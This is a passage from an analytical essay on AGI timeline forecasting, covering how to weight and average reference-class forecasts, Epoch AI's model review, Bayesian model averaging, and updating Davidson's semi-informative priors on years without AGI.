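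In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander similarly keeps some probability for dates after 2045, partly in case he is fundamentally wrong and partly to "leave space for the Outside View argument". By this he means that some smart people, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, seem to think a late date is possible. So he is giving weight to the judgment of people who disagree with him, more than to a rate from any set of past cases.

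### Choosing weights to fit a date

Forecasters who set weights by judgment can choose the ones that give the date they already believe. Suppose a forecaster has a first-trial probability of 1/300, which gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, and a task-length trend that she thinks gives 80%. If she puts 10% of the weight on the trend, her forecast is 10%, and if she puts 60% on it, her forecast is 49%. She could defend the low weight on the grounds that the trend covers seven years and mostly software, or the high weight on the grounds that it is the only evidence about current AI. Both arguments are reasonable, so neither she nor anyone else can easily tell whether she chose the weight because of the argument or because of the date.

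The same doubt came up about Cotra's model. Another forecaster changed its inputs to values he thought more accurate, which moved the median from about 2050 to about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that his intuition had come first. He replied that working with the model had changed his intuition, and the result is consistent with either account.

A forecaster can guard against this by writing down her initial guess before she sets the weights, and setting the weights before she calculates the answer. The non-expert with the published weights had recorded an initial overall median of around 2070 for transformative AI, but his weighted forecast gave only a 37% chance by 2100. The change is some evidence that he did not choose the weights to confirm his first guess, though it does not show that they were good.

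It also helps to ask somebody else to weigh the classes from descriptions that leave out the rates. A forecaster working alone can imagine that a class had implied the opposite answer. For example, she can ask whether she would still give mathematical conjectures the least weight if they had been resolved ten times faster, at 1/17 a year. If her weight would change, the date that the class implies is influencing it. Finally, she can publish the forecasts that result from halving or doubling each weight, so that readers who disagree with her weights can find their own answer.

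### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlapping classes can distort the weights even when the forecaster has no preferred date. Suppose she gives equal weight to four forecasts for 2036, treating them all as forecasts of AGI: 2.6% from scientific goals, 4% from Hanson's growth modes, 10% from Roodman's curve, and 70% from the task-length trend. The average is 22%. She then discovers the Pareto version of the growth modes, which gives 1%, and adds it as a fifth class. Her forecast falls to 18%, although the Pareto version is only another fit to the same historical data.

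The remedy is to group the classes by the evidence behind them, give each group a weight, and divide that weight among its members. If economic history, scientific goals and the task-length trend each get a third, the original forecast is 27%, and adding the Pareto version lowers it only to 26%. The forecaster still has to decide what counts as a group, but adding variants no longer changes the forecast much.

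Evidence can also be counted twice through other people's forecasts. The non-expert gave Cotra's model 16% of the weight in his forecast through the outside view and used his own version of it for part of his inside view, which brought its total to nearly 19%. The people whose opinions he included may have relied on it as well. Averaging the forecasts of experts who disagree has the same problem, because they have often read the same reports and each other's arguments.

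People's overall judgments may already reflect the models, so it is safer to keep the two apart, as Epoch AI did by averaging each group separately. A forecaster who wants to use both should first find out what each person relied on. If an expert's forecast is mostly Cotra's model with a few adjustments, only the adjustments are new evidence.

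## Averaging the forecasts

After choosing her weights, a forecaster still has to combine several probabilities into one. Suppose she gives equal weight to two forecasts of AGI by 2036: 2.6% from a first-trial probability of 1/300, and 60% from a cautious reading of the task-length trend. One common averaging method gives 31%, and another gives 17%.

The 31% is a linear average, the weighted mean of the two probabilities. The 17% is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 2.6% corresponds to odds of 0.027, and 60% to odds of 1.5. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of 0.20, which is a probability of 17%. With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the formulas are:

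linear average: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

geometric mean of odds: p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × [p₂/(1 − p₂)]^w₂

The two averages differ most when one forecast is extreme. If the lower forecast were 0.26% instead of 2.6%, the linear average would fall only from 31% to 30%, but the geometric mean would fall from 17% to 6%.

### What each average assumes

The linear average is correct if exactly one model is right and each model's weight is the chance that that model is right. If a model with a 50% weight forecasts 60%, there is a 50% chance that the true probability is 60%, which adds 30 percentage points to the average whatever the other model forecasts.

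The geometric mean suits forecasts from people who have all studied the question and reached an overall view. Someone who gives 0.26% rather than 2.6% has presumably seen strong evidence against early AGI, and the linear average reflects almost none of it. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that argues for the linear average, simulated experts who watched the same evidence but stopped at different times. The geometric mean did better because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had watched for longer.

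The geometric mean of odds has also done slightly better in practice. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.116, against 0.122 for the linear average, with both giving more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the errors were 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting reduced the error about twice as much as using the geometric mean did.

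If the weights stay fixed, the order of averaging and updating on news affects the linear average but not the geometric mean. Suppose some news is four times as probable if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Updating on it raises the forecasts of 2.6% and 60% to 9.6% and 86%, and their geometric mean is then 44%. Updating the original geometric mean of 17% also gives 44%. The linear average of the updated forecasts is 48%, but updating the original linear average of 31% gives 65%. This discrepancy disappears if the forecaster updates her weights too. The news was more probable under the model that gave 60%, so that model's weight should rise from 50% to 72%, which makes the linear average of the updated forecasts 65%.

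Averaging probabilities or log odds doesn't work when forecasters have independent evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50% and, after finding separate evidence, both move to 25%. Either average gives 25%, but someone who knew about both pieces of evidence should give 10%.

### Adding up the periods

The main objection in the post is that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose that exactly one of three events must happen, and that each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

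Forecasts of AGI have the same problem, because AGI can arrive in only one period. Cotra's model gives a 47% chance of arrival by 2050, 31% between 2050 and 2100, and 22% later or never. Davidson's gives 11%, 9% and 80%. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the odds gives 24.9% by 2050 and 48.5% by 2100, which implies 23.6% between 2050 and 2100. But applying the same method directly to the 31% and 9% gives 17.4%. One could instead take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each of the three periods and rescale the results to total 100%, but the chance by 2050 would then be 27.9%. The linear average gives 29% by 2050 and 20% between 2050 and 2100, regardless of how the periods are divided.

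A forecaster can avoid contradicting herself by always averaging the odds of arrival by a given date, because the combined curve then never falls. The result still depends on how she framed the question.

For reference classes, the geometric mean has a worse fault. taw's class of beliefs in a new world had a success rate of zero. If the forecaster gives that class even 1% of the weight, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the rates of the other classes. An expert who is that confident may know something, but a reference class may have an extreme rate only because it contains few cases. The linear average limits this effect, because a class with 1% of the weight can lower the result by at most one percentage point.

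### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's review of forecasts from 2022 and early 2023 used both averages. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Cotra's biological anchors model is itself a weighted mixture. It takes several estimates of the computation AGI might need, from about 10²⁴ operations to 10⁵², and projects when developers could afford each one. The whole brain emulation model has separate dates for the hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience, and uses the latest as the date emulation arrives.

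| Model | Average weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Davidson's method | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Growth modes | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Discoveries in AI | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% |

Epoch AI took a linear average of the models' forecasts because the models start from different assumptions. The average gives an 8% chance by 2030, 27% by 2050, 54% by 2100 and 90% by 3022, with a median of 2089.

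It used the geometric mean for five forecasts based on judgment, on the grounds that these already took everything into account. They came from Samotsvety (weight 0.40), Metaculus (0.23), Cotra's personal view (0.17), Karnofsky (0.12) and a survey of AI researchers (0.08). Their combined median was 2045, 44 years earlier than the models' median. The choice of average explains almost none of this gap. The judgment-based forecasts give a 57% probability by 2050 with either average, because none of them is far from the others.

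The argument for the linear average requires exactly one set of assumptions to be true, but the five models don't exclude each other. Cotra could be right about how much computation AGI needs while Davidson is right about how often ambitious research succeeds, and Davidson's figure for computation draws on the same biological estimates. All five could also be wrong. Epoch AI scaled each person's weights to add up to 1, so a staff member who thought there was a 40% chance that every model was badly wrong couldn't show this in the average. The linear average is still the better choice here, but its weights are ratings of trust more than probabilities.

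### Do the weights or the method matter more?

Epoch AI concluded that its combined dates for the models were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the averaging method. In the published figures, the weights that staff members gave biological anchors ranged from 0.14 to 0.83.

| Weights | Average | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff average | Linear | 6% | 29% | 51% |
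| Staff average | Geometric | 6% | 24% | 51% |
| Most trust in biological anchors | Linear | 7% | 41% | 69% |
| Most trust in biological anchors | Geometric | 7% | 39% | 70% |
| Least trust in biological anchors | Linear | 5% | 16% | 33% |
| Least trust in biological anchors | Geometric | 4% | 13% | 31% |

The linear results for the staff average differ slightly from the published ones because Epoch AI first fitted a smooth curve to each model, which noticeably changed the figures for the early years. For example, the published 8% for 2030 equals the highest of the five inputs, whereas a weighted average of those inputs would be lower.

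Changing the averaging method moves the answer for 2050 by at most five percentage points, whereas switching from one staff member's weights to another's moves it by 25. For 2100, the method makes almost no difference. So for AGI this century, the weights matter more than the method, which is the opposite of the review's conclusion.

It is right about the distant future, as a simpler case shows. Suppose two forecasts have equal weights. Each has a constant yearly chance of AGI, and their medians are 30 and 300 years away. The table includes a continuous version of the geometric mean, which combines the chances of arrival in each year and rescales them to total 100%.

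| Method | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 78 years | 697 years |
| Geometric mean of odds by each date | 78 years | 211 years |
| Geometric mean, continuous version | 55 years | 181 years |

The first two medians agree because either way of averaging two equally weighted forecasts gives 50% when one forecast is as far above 50% as the other is below it. But the two averages' 90% dates are almost five centuries apart. Changing the weight on the slower forecast from 40% to 60% moves the linear average's median from 60 to 108 years, and its 90% date only from 600 to 775 years. Epoch AI's 90% date of 3022 therefore comes mostly from the averaging method, while its chance of AGI by 2050 depends mainly on whom it asked for weights.

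### Why the combined median is so late

The combined median is the date by which the average probability reaches 50%, so it has to be calculated from the curves, not by averaging the medians. In the two-forecast example it is 78 years, when the faster forecast has reached 84% and the slower one 16%. Averaging the medians gives 165 years, more than twice as long. If the slower forecast had a median of 3,000 years, the combined median would rise only to 147 years, but the mean of the medians would be 1,515.

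The same mistake would add about a century to Epoch AI's result. The weighted mean of the five medians is about 2200, using the medians given earlier for Davidson's simple model (2380) and growth modes (2240), and assuming a median of 3000 for discoveries in AI.

The correct method still gives a late date because of the long tails. The four models other than biological anchors have half the weight but together contribute only 12 percentage points by 2100. Biological anchors therefore has to contribute 38 of its possible 50 points to bring the total to 50%. The combined median falls roughly when that model, whose own median was 2052, reaches 76%.

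This also makes the combined date slow to respond to evidence about AI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander judges that Cotra's premises were largely correct but her conclusion was about twenty years too late. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), which carried the essay in March, puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Moving the biological anchors curve twenty years earlier, with the rest of the review unchanged, would raise the combined chance of AGI by 2050 only from 29% to about 35%, and the median would still fall in the 2080s.

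Forecasts based on judgment have moved further. The Metaculus median in Epoch AI's review was 2039. By February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

A linear average is also generally wider than the forecasts that go into it. Its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. Two forecasts centred on 2040 and 2100, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, combine into one with a standard deviation of about 32 years. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, explains that this makes the average underconfident when the separate forecasts are well calibrated, but can correct for overconfidence when they are too narrow. Nobody knows whether forecasts of AGI are well calibrated or overconfident.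 The extra width does at least show how much the models disagree, which a single median does not show.

### Bayesian model averaging

Somebody chose the weights in all these averages, but Bayesian model averaging calculates them from data. The forecaster gives each model a prior weight, multiplies it by the probability that the model assigned to what happened, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and takes a linear average. A hyperprior over update rules works this way, using the years without AGI as data.

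Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one model generated all the data. In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, Minka (2002) calls it "soft model selection" because it spreads weight across models only while there is too little data to pick one.

Minka's example has three overlapping circles and a set of points, each marked "o" if it lies inside at least two circles and "x" otherwise. Each circle is a model that predicts "o" for the points inside it. Every model gets some points wrong, but a majority vote among the three classifies every point correctly. Bayesian model averaging starts near the equal vote and gets worse with more data, because it shifts weight to whichever circle makes slightly fewer mistakes. Even with error rates of 20% and 19.99%, the better circle would eventually get all the weight.

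Bayesian model averaging can quickly concentrate weight on one model. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, calculate that a model with 95 correct answers out of 100 gets 17 times the weight of one with 94. They tested the method on 50 data sets, using ten decision trees as the models. It was right 81.6% of the time on average, slightly less than a single tree, at 82.4%. They also tested Bayesian model combination, which treats each possible set of weights as a hypothesis and uses the data to judge which mixtures predict well. It was right 83.9% of the time, but its lead over boosting, a standard technique that scored 83.6%, was not statistically significant.

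AGI belongs to several reference classes at once, and each captures part of what determines its arrival date. The classes are therefore more like the circles than like rival theories of which one must be true. If a forecaster treats them as rivals, a run of evidence that slightly favours one class can remove the others from the average, along with whatever was right in them.

Bayesian model combination would avoid that error, but it needs many outcomes to learn which mixtures work. Whole data sets were available for the decision trees, but AGI will arrive only once. A forecaster could instead learn from the arrival dates of other technologies if she had reference-class forecasts for enough of them.

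### When equal weights win

With so little data, a forecaster might give every class the same weight. Wang and colleagues describe decades of studies in which a simple average was often more accurate than one with weights carefully estimated from past errors. This result is known as the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series.

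The usual explanation is that good weights help only a little and are hard to estimate. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent errors, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give the combined forecast a variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only slightly worse. If a forecaster with few past cases overestimates the difference and chooses 80% and 20%, the variance is 0.70. She beats equal weights only if she puts between 50% and 70% on the better forecast.

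*From Many Models, One* (2025) cites a result by Elliott and Liao that, for unbiased forecasts, the gain from ideal weights can be small even without estimation error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) reports that errors in the forecasting models themselves can easily be much larger than the effect of the weights, so two sets of weights must differ a great deal before anyone can tell which is better.

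*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when equal weights are best. The variance of a forecast's errors, plus their covariances with the errors of every other forecast, must come to the same total for all the forecasts. In data on how far American shares outperform Treasury bills, this was roughly true for forecasts one month ahead, but not for forecasts one or two years ahead, where estimated weights did better.

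The closest comparison to AGI is a meteorological study that also forecasts when something will happen. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) combined two forecasts of the first hard freeze of autumn at 103 places in and around Norway. The better forecast alone had an error score of 0.0748, compared with 0.0747 for the equally weighted average and 0.0723 for a linear average with weights estimated from 19 other years. In simulations, equal weights did especially badly when one source was biased or much worse than the other. When one source was inferior and only 20 past cases were available, every method of combining the two did worse than the better source alone.

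### Equal weights for reference classes

The case against estimated weights is even stronger for AGI, because there are no past arrivals to estimate them from. Epoch AI's staff looked at the same five models and gave biological anchors weights from 14% to 83%, so at least some of those weights must be far from the best ones.

Equal weights do well when the forecasts are about equally accurate and their errors tend to cancel, but reference classes give little reason to expect either. If ignoring recent AI makes the forecast from Hanson's growth modes too late, it probably makes the one from Davidson's base rates too late as well, and averaging them would not remove the shared error. Poor weights also matter more here than they did with variances of 1 and 1.5, where they did little harm. When one model gives 47% by 2050 and another gives 8%, moving half the weight from one to the other changes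 the answer by about 20 percentage points.

The result of equal weighting also depends on which models are included. Equal weights on all five of Epoch AI's models give a 20% chance of AGI by 2050. Equal weights on the two models that the staff trusted most give 29%, the same as the staff's average weights give. Unlike reference classes, forecasters are at least separate people who can be counted.

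Equal weights are therefore more useful as a check than as a default. A forecaster can give each group of related classes the same weight and compare the resulting forecast with her own. If the two are very different, the difference comes from her judgment about which evidence is relevant. The studies of equal weights give her reason to doubt that she can make such judgments precisely, but no reason to think that the equally weighted forecast is close to the truth.

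## Updating the weights as years pass without AGI

An update rule combines a first-trial probability, a start date and a definition of a trial to give a chance of AGI by each year. A hyperprior is a set of starting weights over several update rules, which the forecaster revises according to how well each rule predicted what happened. Using a hyperprior is a form of Bayesian model averaging. There are no past arrivals of AGI from which to learn the weights, but the forecaster can use the fact that AGI has not arrived so far, because some rules gave that a much lower probability than others did.

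### How the weights change

The forecaster starts with the weights she would have chosen in 1956. She works out the chance that each rule gave to there being no AGI by now, multiplies the rule's weight by that chance, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With a first-trial probability of 1/m and one imagined success, the formula is:

chance of no AGI in the first N trials = (m − 1) / (m − 1 + N)

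Davidson gives an example with three rules that count calendar years from 1956. Their first-trial probabilities are 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, and they start with equal weights. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of that outcome was 9/73, or 12%, under the 1/10 rule, 61% under the 1/100 rule and 94% under the 1/1000 rule. Dividing each chance by their sum, 167%, gives new weights of 7%, 36% and 56%.

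As of the end of 2020, the three rules give an 18%, 8.9% and 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036. The average is 9.5% with equal weights and 5.4% with the revised weights. At the end of 2026, after 70 years without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 3.3% with the revised weights and 5.9% with equal weights.

The next table follows the weights over time, supposing that AGI still has not arrived by 2100.

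| End of | Weight on 1/10 | Weight on 1/100 | Weight on 1/1000 | Chance of AGI in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.7% |
| 1966 | 20% | 38% | 42% | 1.4% |
| 1976 | 15% | 39% | 46% | 0.9% |
| 1996 | 10% | 38% | 52% | 0.5% |
| 2020 | 7% | 36% | 56% | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 7% | 36% | 57% | 0.4% |
| 2100 | 4% | 30% | 65% | 0.2% |

Half of the weight the 1/10 rule lost by 2020 was lost in the first ten years. The 1/100 rule gained weight until the late 1970s, because the early failures counted mainly against the 1/10 rule. From 2020 to 2026, no rule's weight changed by more than a percentage point. The forecast for 2036 fell from 5.4% to 3.3%, almost entirely because less time was left.

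Each failure now lowers the forecast in two ways. It reduces the yearly chance within every rule and moves weight towards the rules that gave failure a higher probability. The forecast therefore falls faster than it would under a single rule, but this is not double counting. In Davidson's check, a rule that starts at 1/300 with half an imagined success falls to 1/500 after a hundred failures. An equal mix of 1/200 and 1/600 has the same average at the start and falls to about 1/550. Imagining 0.65 of a success instead of half in the mix would cancel the difference, so the effect is small.

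The starting weights must leave out the fact that AGI has not arrived, or the forecaster will count it twice. She can give Laplace's rule a low starting weight because a 50% chance of AGI in 1957 would have been absurd even in 1956. But the fact that the 1960s passed without AGI is no reason to give the 1/10 rule a low starting weight, since the revision already accounts for it. Leaving this evidence out is hard in practice because everyone choosing weights today knows that AGI did not arrive in those decades.

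### Why fixed weights don't work

Davidson at first thought that revising the weights was optional. One of his arguments against that view imagines a red button whose behavior was set by a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a sound is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the chance that the coin landed heads drops from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a sound on the second press drops to 14%. Someone with fixed weights would still give 40.5% after a thousand silent presses.

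Fixed weights also lead to contradictions. Davidson imagines that Alex gives equal weight to the theory that each press of a button has a 50% chance of making a sound and the theory that no press ever will. Alex must think there is at most a 50% chance of ever hearing a sound. But if his weights stay fixed, he gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, which compounds to 58% over three presses. Someone betting with him at his own odds could guarantee a profit. If he revises his weights after each silent press, the chances are 25%, 17% and 10%, which compound to 44%.

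The same contradiction appears in forecasts of AGI. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster still gives equal weight to the rules with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. She gets 28% if she averages the chances they give for AGI by 2100, but 30% if she averages the chances they give for each year and compounds the results. With revised weights, both methods give 18%, as long as she keeps revising the weights through each future year in the second calculation.

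### Does it matter that there are no real trials?

Some critics reject the idea of trials. In the comments on Epoch AI's guide to the method, one reader argued that AI research had no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the approach useless. Another replied that many models of innovation make the same assumption. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed Davidson's report, and he discussed the objection at length in his reply.

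In the report itself, he points out that one can treat each rule as a curve that spreads the probability of AGI over the years, without assuming any trials. He doubts that a reasonable curve with a different shape would change his forecast for 2036 by more than a factor of two, if the forecaster kept the same views about how hard AGI is and how much to learn from failure.

A forecaster can revise the weights using only the chance of no AGI by now under each curve. This doesn't require trials either, so the forecaster could include curves based on growth modes or on a guess.

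The shape of a rule's probability curve still affects how much weight the rule loses. The 1/10 rule gave AGI a 53% chance of arriving by 1966, when it was almost certainly out of reach. The rule loses more than half of its weight for that mistake alone, even though a mistake about the 1960s is weak evidence about whether the rule is right about the 2030s. A rule whose curve stayed near zero for the first few decades and then rose steeply would keep much more of its weight.

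### Allowing for AGI being impossible

None of the rules so far allows for the possibility that AGI will never arrive, however long people try. Davidson adds this as a further hypothesis. Under it, each year has a 100% chance of passing without AGI, so its weight can only rise as such years pass. In his test, this hypothesis starts with 20% of the weight and a single calendar-year rule starts with the other 80%. The last two columns of this table give forecasts as of the end of 2026.

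| First-trial probability of the other rule | Weight on "impossible", end of 2020 | Weight on "impossible", end of 2026 | AGI by 2036 under the rule alone | AGI by 2036 with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 21% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 24% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 30% | 5.6% | 3.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 38% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 54% | 10.1% | 4.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 69% | 11.2% | 3.5% |

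A more optimistic rule no longer always gives a higher forecast. If a forecaster starts with 20% of the weight on "impossible" and the rest on a 1/10 rule, 64 failures raise the weight on "impossible" to 67%, leaving only a third for AGI ever arriving. That forecaster now gives AGI by 2036 a lower chance than one who started with a 1/100 rule.

Davidson thinks a rise to 67% is implausible because most experts regard AGI as feasible in principle, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. Six decades without AGI should not convince anyone that it can't be built. He takes the implausibility of this rise as strong evidence against first-trial probabilities of 1/20 or more, and as weak evidence against those of 1/100 or more.

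The conclusion about 1/10 seems right, but the size of the jump depends on using only two hypotheses. If a forecaster believes that AGI is either fairly easy or impossible, any weight she takes off "fairly easy" must go to "impossible". If she instead splits the 80% equally among 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the weight on "impossible" rises only to 31% by the end of 2020. Most of the weight lost by the 1/10 rule then goes to the other two rules, on which AGI is hard but possible.

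For the next ten years, it hardly matters whether AGI is impossible or just extremely difficult. A first-trial probability of 1/10,000 gives a 0.1% chance by 2036, which is nearly the same as zero. The distinction matters in the long run because a forecast that assigns 20% to "impossible" can never rise above 80%.

### Davidson's overall estimates

Davidson's overall estimates combine rules that count calendar years, AI research and training computation, and they also give some weight to AGI being impossible. He set the starting weights by intuition and then revised them to account for the failures up to 2020.

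| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on AI research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in AI research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
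| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high columns are fairly extreme, because each combines several inputs that shift the result in the same direction. The high estimate also starts counting failures in 2000 instead of 1956 for calendar years and research, and assumes somebody will spend $100 billion on a training run by 2036. The low estimate uses half an imagined success, so its yearly chance of AGI falls faster.

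The central estimate rises much more slowly after 2036, partly because each year without AGI lowers the estimated chance that it arrives the next year. Davidson also assumed that after 2036 AI research would grow at only 4.3% a year and spending on the largest training run would stop growing.

Revising the weights barely changes the central estimate. Davidson's central forecasts for 2036 were about 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting research and 15% counting computation. Before any revision, giving each of these 30% of the weight produces a forecast of 8%, since the remaining 10%, on "impossible", adds nothing. The revision has even less effect on the low estimate. Both rules it uses had given at least a 90% chance of no AGI by 2020, so the weight on "impossible" rises only from 20% to 21%. The starting weights matter much more than the revision. Moving 20 percentage points of weight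 from calendar years to computation would add about two points to the central forecast.

Robin Hanson also reviewed the report. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout, so that readers have to search for them. A hyperprior makes this problem worse because every rule brings its own assumptions. For example, Davidson divides the 30% on computation among three rules, giving 5% to the one that converts computation into research, 10% to the one based on thirty years of a brain's computation, and 15% to the one based on evolution. That split appears only in an appendix, although the three rules differ in their start dates and in how much computation they imply AGI needs.

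Davidson also published an online tool that lets readers enter their own weights. Readers who were confident in 2021 that AGI was not yet close can use it to rule out AGI until a later year than 2020. Ruling out AGI until the end of 2025 cut his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. That period has now passed without AGI, so his central inputs give 4.6% as of the end of 2025, if we keep his 2021 assumptions about the growth of research and computation.

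### Rules that the failures barely test

Davidson concludes that the failures to develop AGI up to 2020 tend to prevent a forecast above 15% for AGI by 2036. This holds for rules that count failures from 1956, but a rule that starts counting late includes few failures, so they limit its forecast less.

He tested this by pairing his 1/300 calendar-year rule with several other rules in turn, each starting at 50% of the weight. One of them counts computation from 1956 and treats a 1% increase in computation as worth as much as a 1% increase in research. Its weight had fallen to 23% by 2020, which lowered the combined forecast from 13% to 8.3%. Another is the rule based on evolution, under which very few trials had failed by 2020, so AGI had almost no chance of arriving before then. Its weight rose to 55%, and because it has the higher forecast of the two, the combined forecast rose from 13%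 to 14%.

An extreme example is a rule that gives AGI no chance before 2027 and a first-trial probability of 1/10 from then on. This rule forecasts a 53% chance by 2036, and its record so far is perfect. If it starts with the same weight as the 1/300 rule, it has 55% of the weight by the end of 2026, and the combined forecast is 30%. If it starts with 5% of the weight, it has 6% by the end of 2026, and the combined forecast is 5.7%. Seventy years without AGI can't help a forecaster choose between these two forecasts, because the late rule and a rule on which AGI is impossible predicted the same history.

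So a late start needs some other justification. One is computing power, since it is reasonable to think that AGI was out of reach while the largest computers were far weaker than a brain. A start date of 2027 chosen only because 2027 is next year has no justification and should get almost no starting weight. Judging such reasons requires considering what AGI needs, which means using the inside view.

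### How much the failures show

The years without AGI are weak evidence for choosing among the rules that Davidson considers most plausible. The 64 years to 2020 had a 94% chance of passing without AGI under the 1/1000 rule and a 61% chance under the 1/100 rule, so they favour the 1/1000 rule by only about 1.5 to 1. If the two rules start with equal weights, they end up with 61% and 39%. This lowers the probability of AGI by 2036, as estimated at the end of 2020, from 5.2% to 4.4%.

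Waiting longer does not help much in choosing between the rules. It would take about 123 years of failure to favour the 1/1000 rule by 2 to 1, about 785 years for 5 to 1, and about 99,000 years for 10 to 1. The ratio grows slowly because the yearly chance of AGI falls under both rules after every failure. After a few thousand years, both rules would imply that AGI is very hard, and their forecasts for the next century would be almost the same.

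Evidence about AI itself can easily outweigh the evidence from years without AGI. Its strength is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Viewed from 1956, the median arrival date is about 2055 under the 1/100 rule and about 2955 under the 1/1000 rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of AI as capable as today's by 2026 was 30% if the 1/100 rule is right and 3% if the 1/1000 rule is right, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. At the end of 2026, the failures alone leave the weights at 39% on the 1/100 rule and 61% on the 1/1000 rule. Multiplying the odds by 10 changes these to 86% and 14%. It would take 99,000 years of failure to shift the odds by the same factor in the other direction.

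The 30% and 3% are guesses, and the rules don't cover what AI should be able to do on the way to AGI. The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, as with overlapping classes. For example, using one ratio of 10 for AI's results in mathematics and another for its results in software would double-count evidence, because those results come largely from the same models.

Davidson thought that the state of AI in 2021 should lower the chance of AGI in the following few years, because AI was far from matching people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. He wrote that the size of the adjustment should depend on how wide the gap was, how fast AI was closing it, how steady that progress would be, and how sure one was of all this. AI now completes some research tasks unaided, so the same considerations point towards an earlier date than his method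 gives.

### When the evidence calls for a new class

Even strong evidence has little effect on the forecast if the forecaster uses it only to reweight the rules. In the example, the likelihood ratio of 10 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.7% to 4.9%. A ratio of a million could raise it only to 5.6%, the forecast of the 1/100 rule, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest forecast in it. Adding more optimistic rules wouldn't raise the forecast much either, because no calendar-year rule that starts in 1956 with one imagined success can now give more than 12.5%, however high its first-trial probability.

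The ceiling exists because the rules differ only in their assumptions about how hard AGI was to begin with. AI's abilities are mostly evidence of how much work remains, which none of these rules represents. Someone sure that AGI would take about a century could still learn a great deal from what AI can do after seventy years.

One remedy is to apply the evidence directly to whether AGI will arrive by 2036. If today's AI is ten times as probable in a world where AGI arrives by then as in a world where it doesn't, a starting chance of 2.7% rises to 22%. This is far above the 4.9% from reweighting, although the likelihood ratio is 10 in both cases. A forecaster who reports a likelihood ratio therefore has to say which hypotheses it compares. Starting from Davidson's 4.6%, a forecaster would need a ratio of about 21 to reach even odds.

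Nick Beckstead made a similar move in 2022, when he worked at the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its forecasts. He took Davidson's 8% by 2036 as one of several starting points, then factored in the further progress he expected in hardware and algorithms. He also factored in his view that AGI might need anything from about the computation of a brain to somewhat less than that of evolution. He arrived at a 20% chance of AGI by the start of 2043 and 60% by 2100. He defined AGI by its economic effect, which had to be as large as that of cheap replacements for all human labour. Beckstead described his forecast as a blend of intuitive models and gave no likelihood ratios. If he had started from Davidson's 20% by 2100, and both meant the same thing by AGI, his other evidence would have had to multiply the odds by six to reach 60%.

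The other remedy is to add a class that does reflect how near AGI is, such as the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Suppose a cautious reading of the trend gives a 60% chance by 2036. If the forecaster gives this class 20% of the weight and splits the rest 39 to 61 between the 1/100 and 1/1000 rules, her forecast is 14%. Giving the class half the weight raises her forecast to 31%. Each ten percentage points of weight on the new class add nearly six points to the forecast, so the choice of this weight affects the forecast more than all the failures since 1956.

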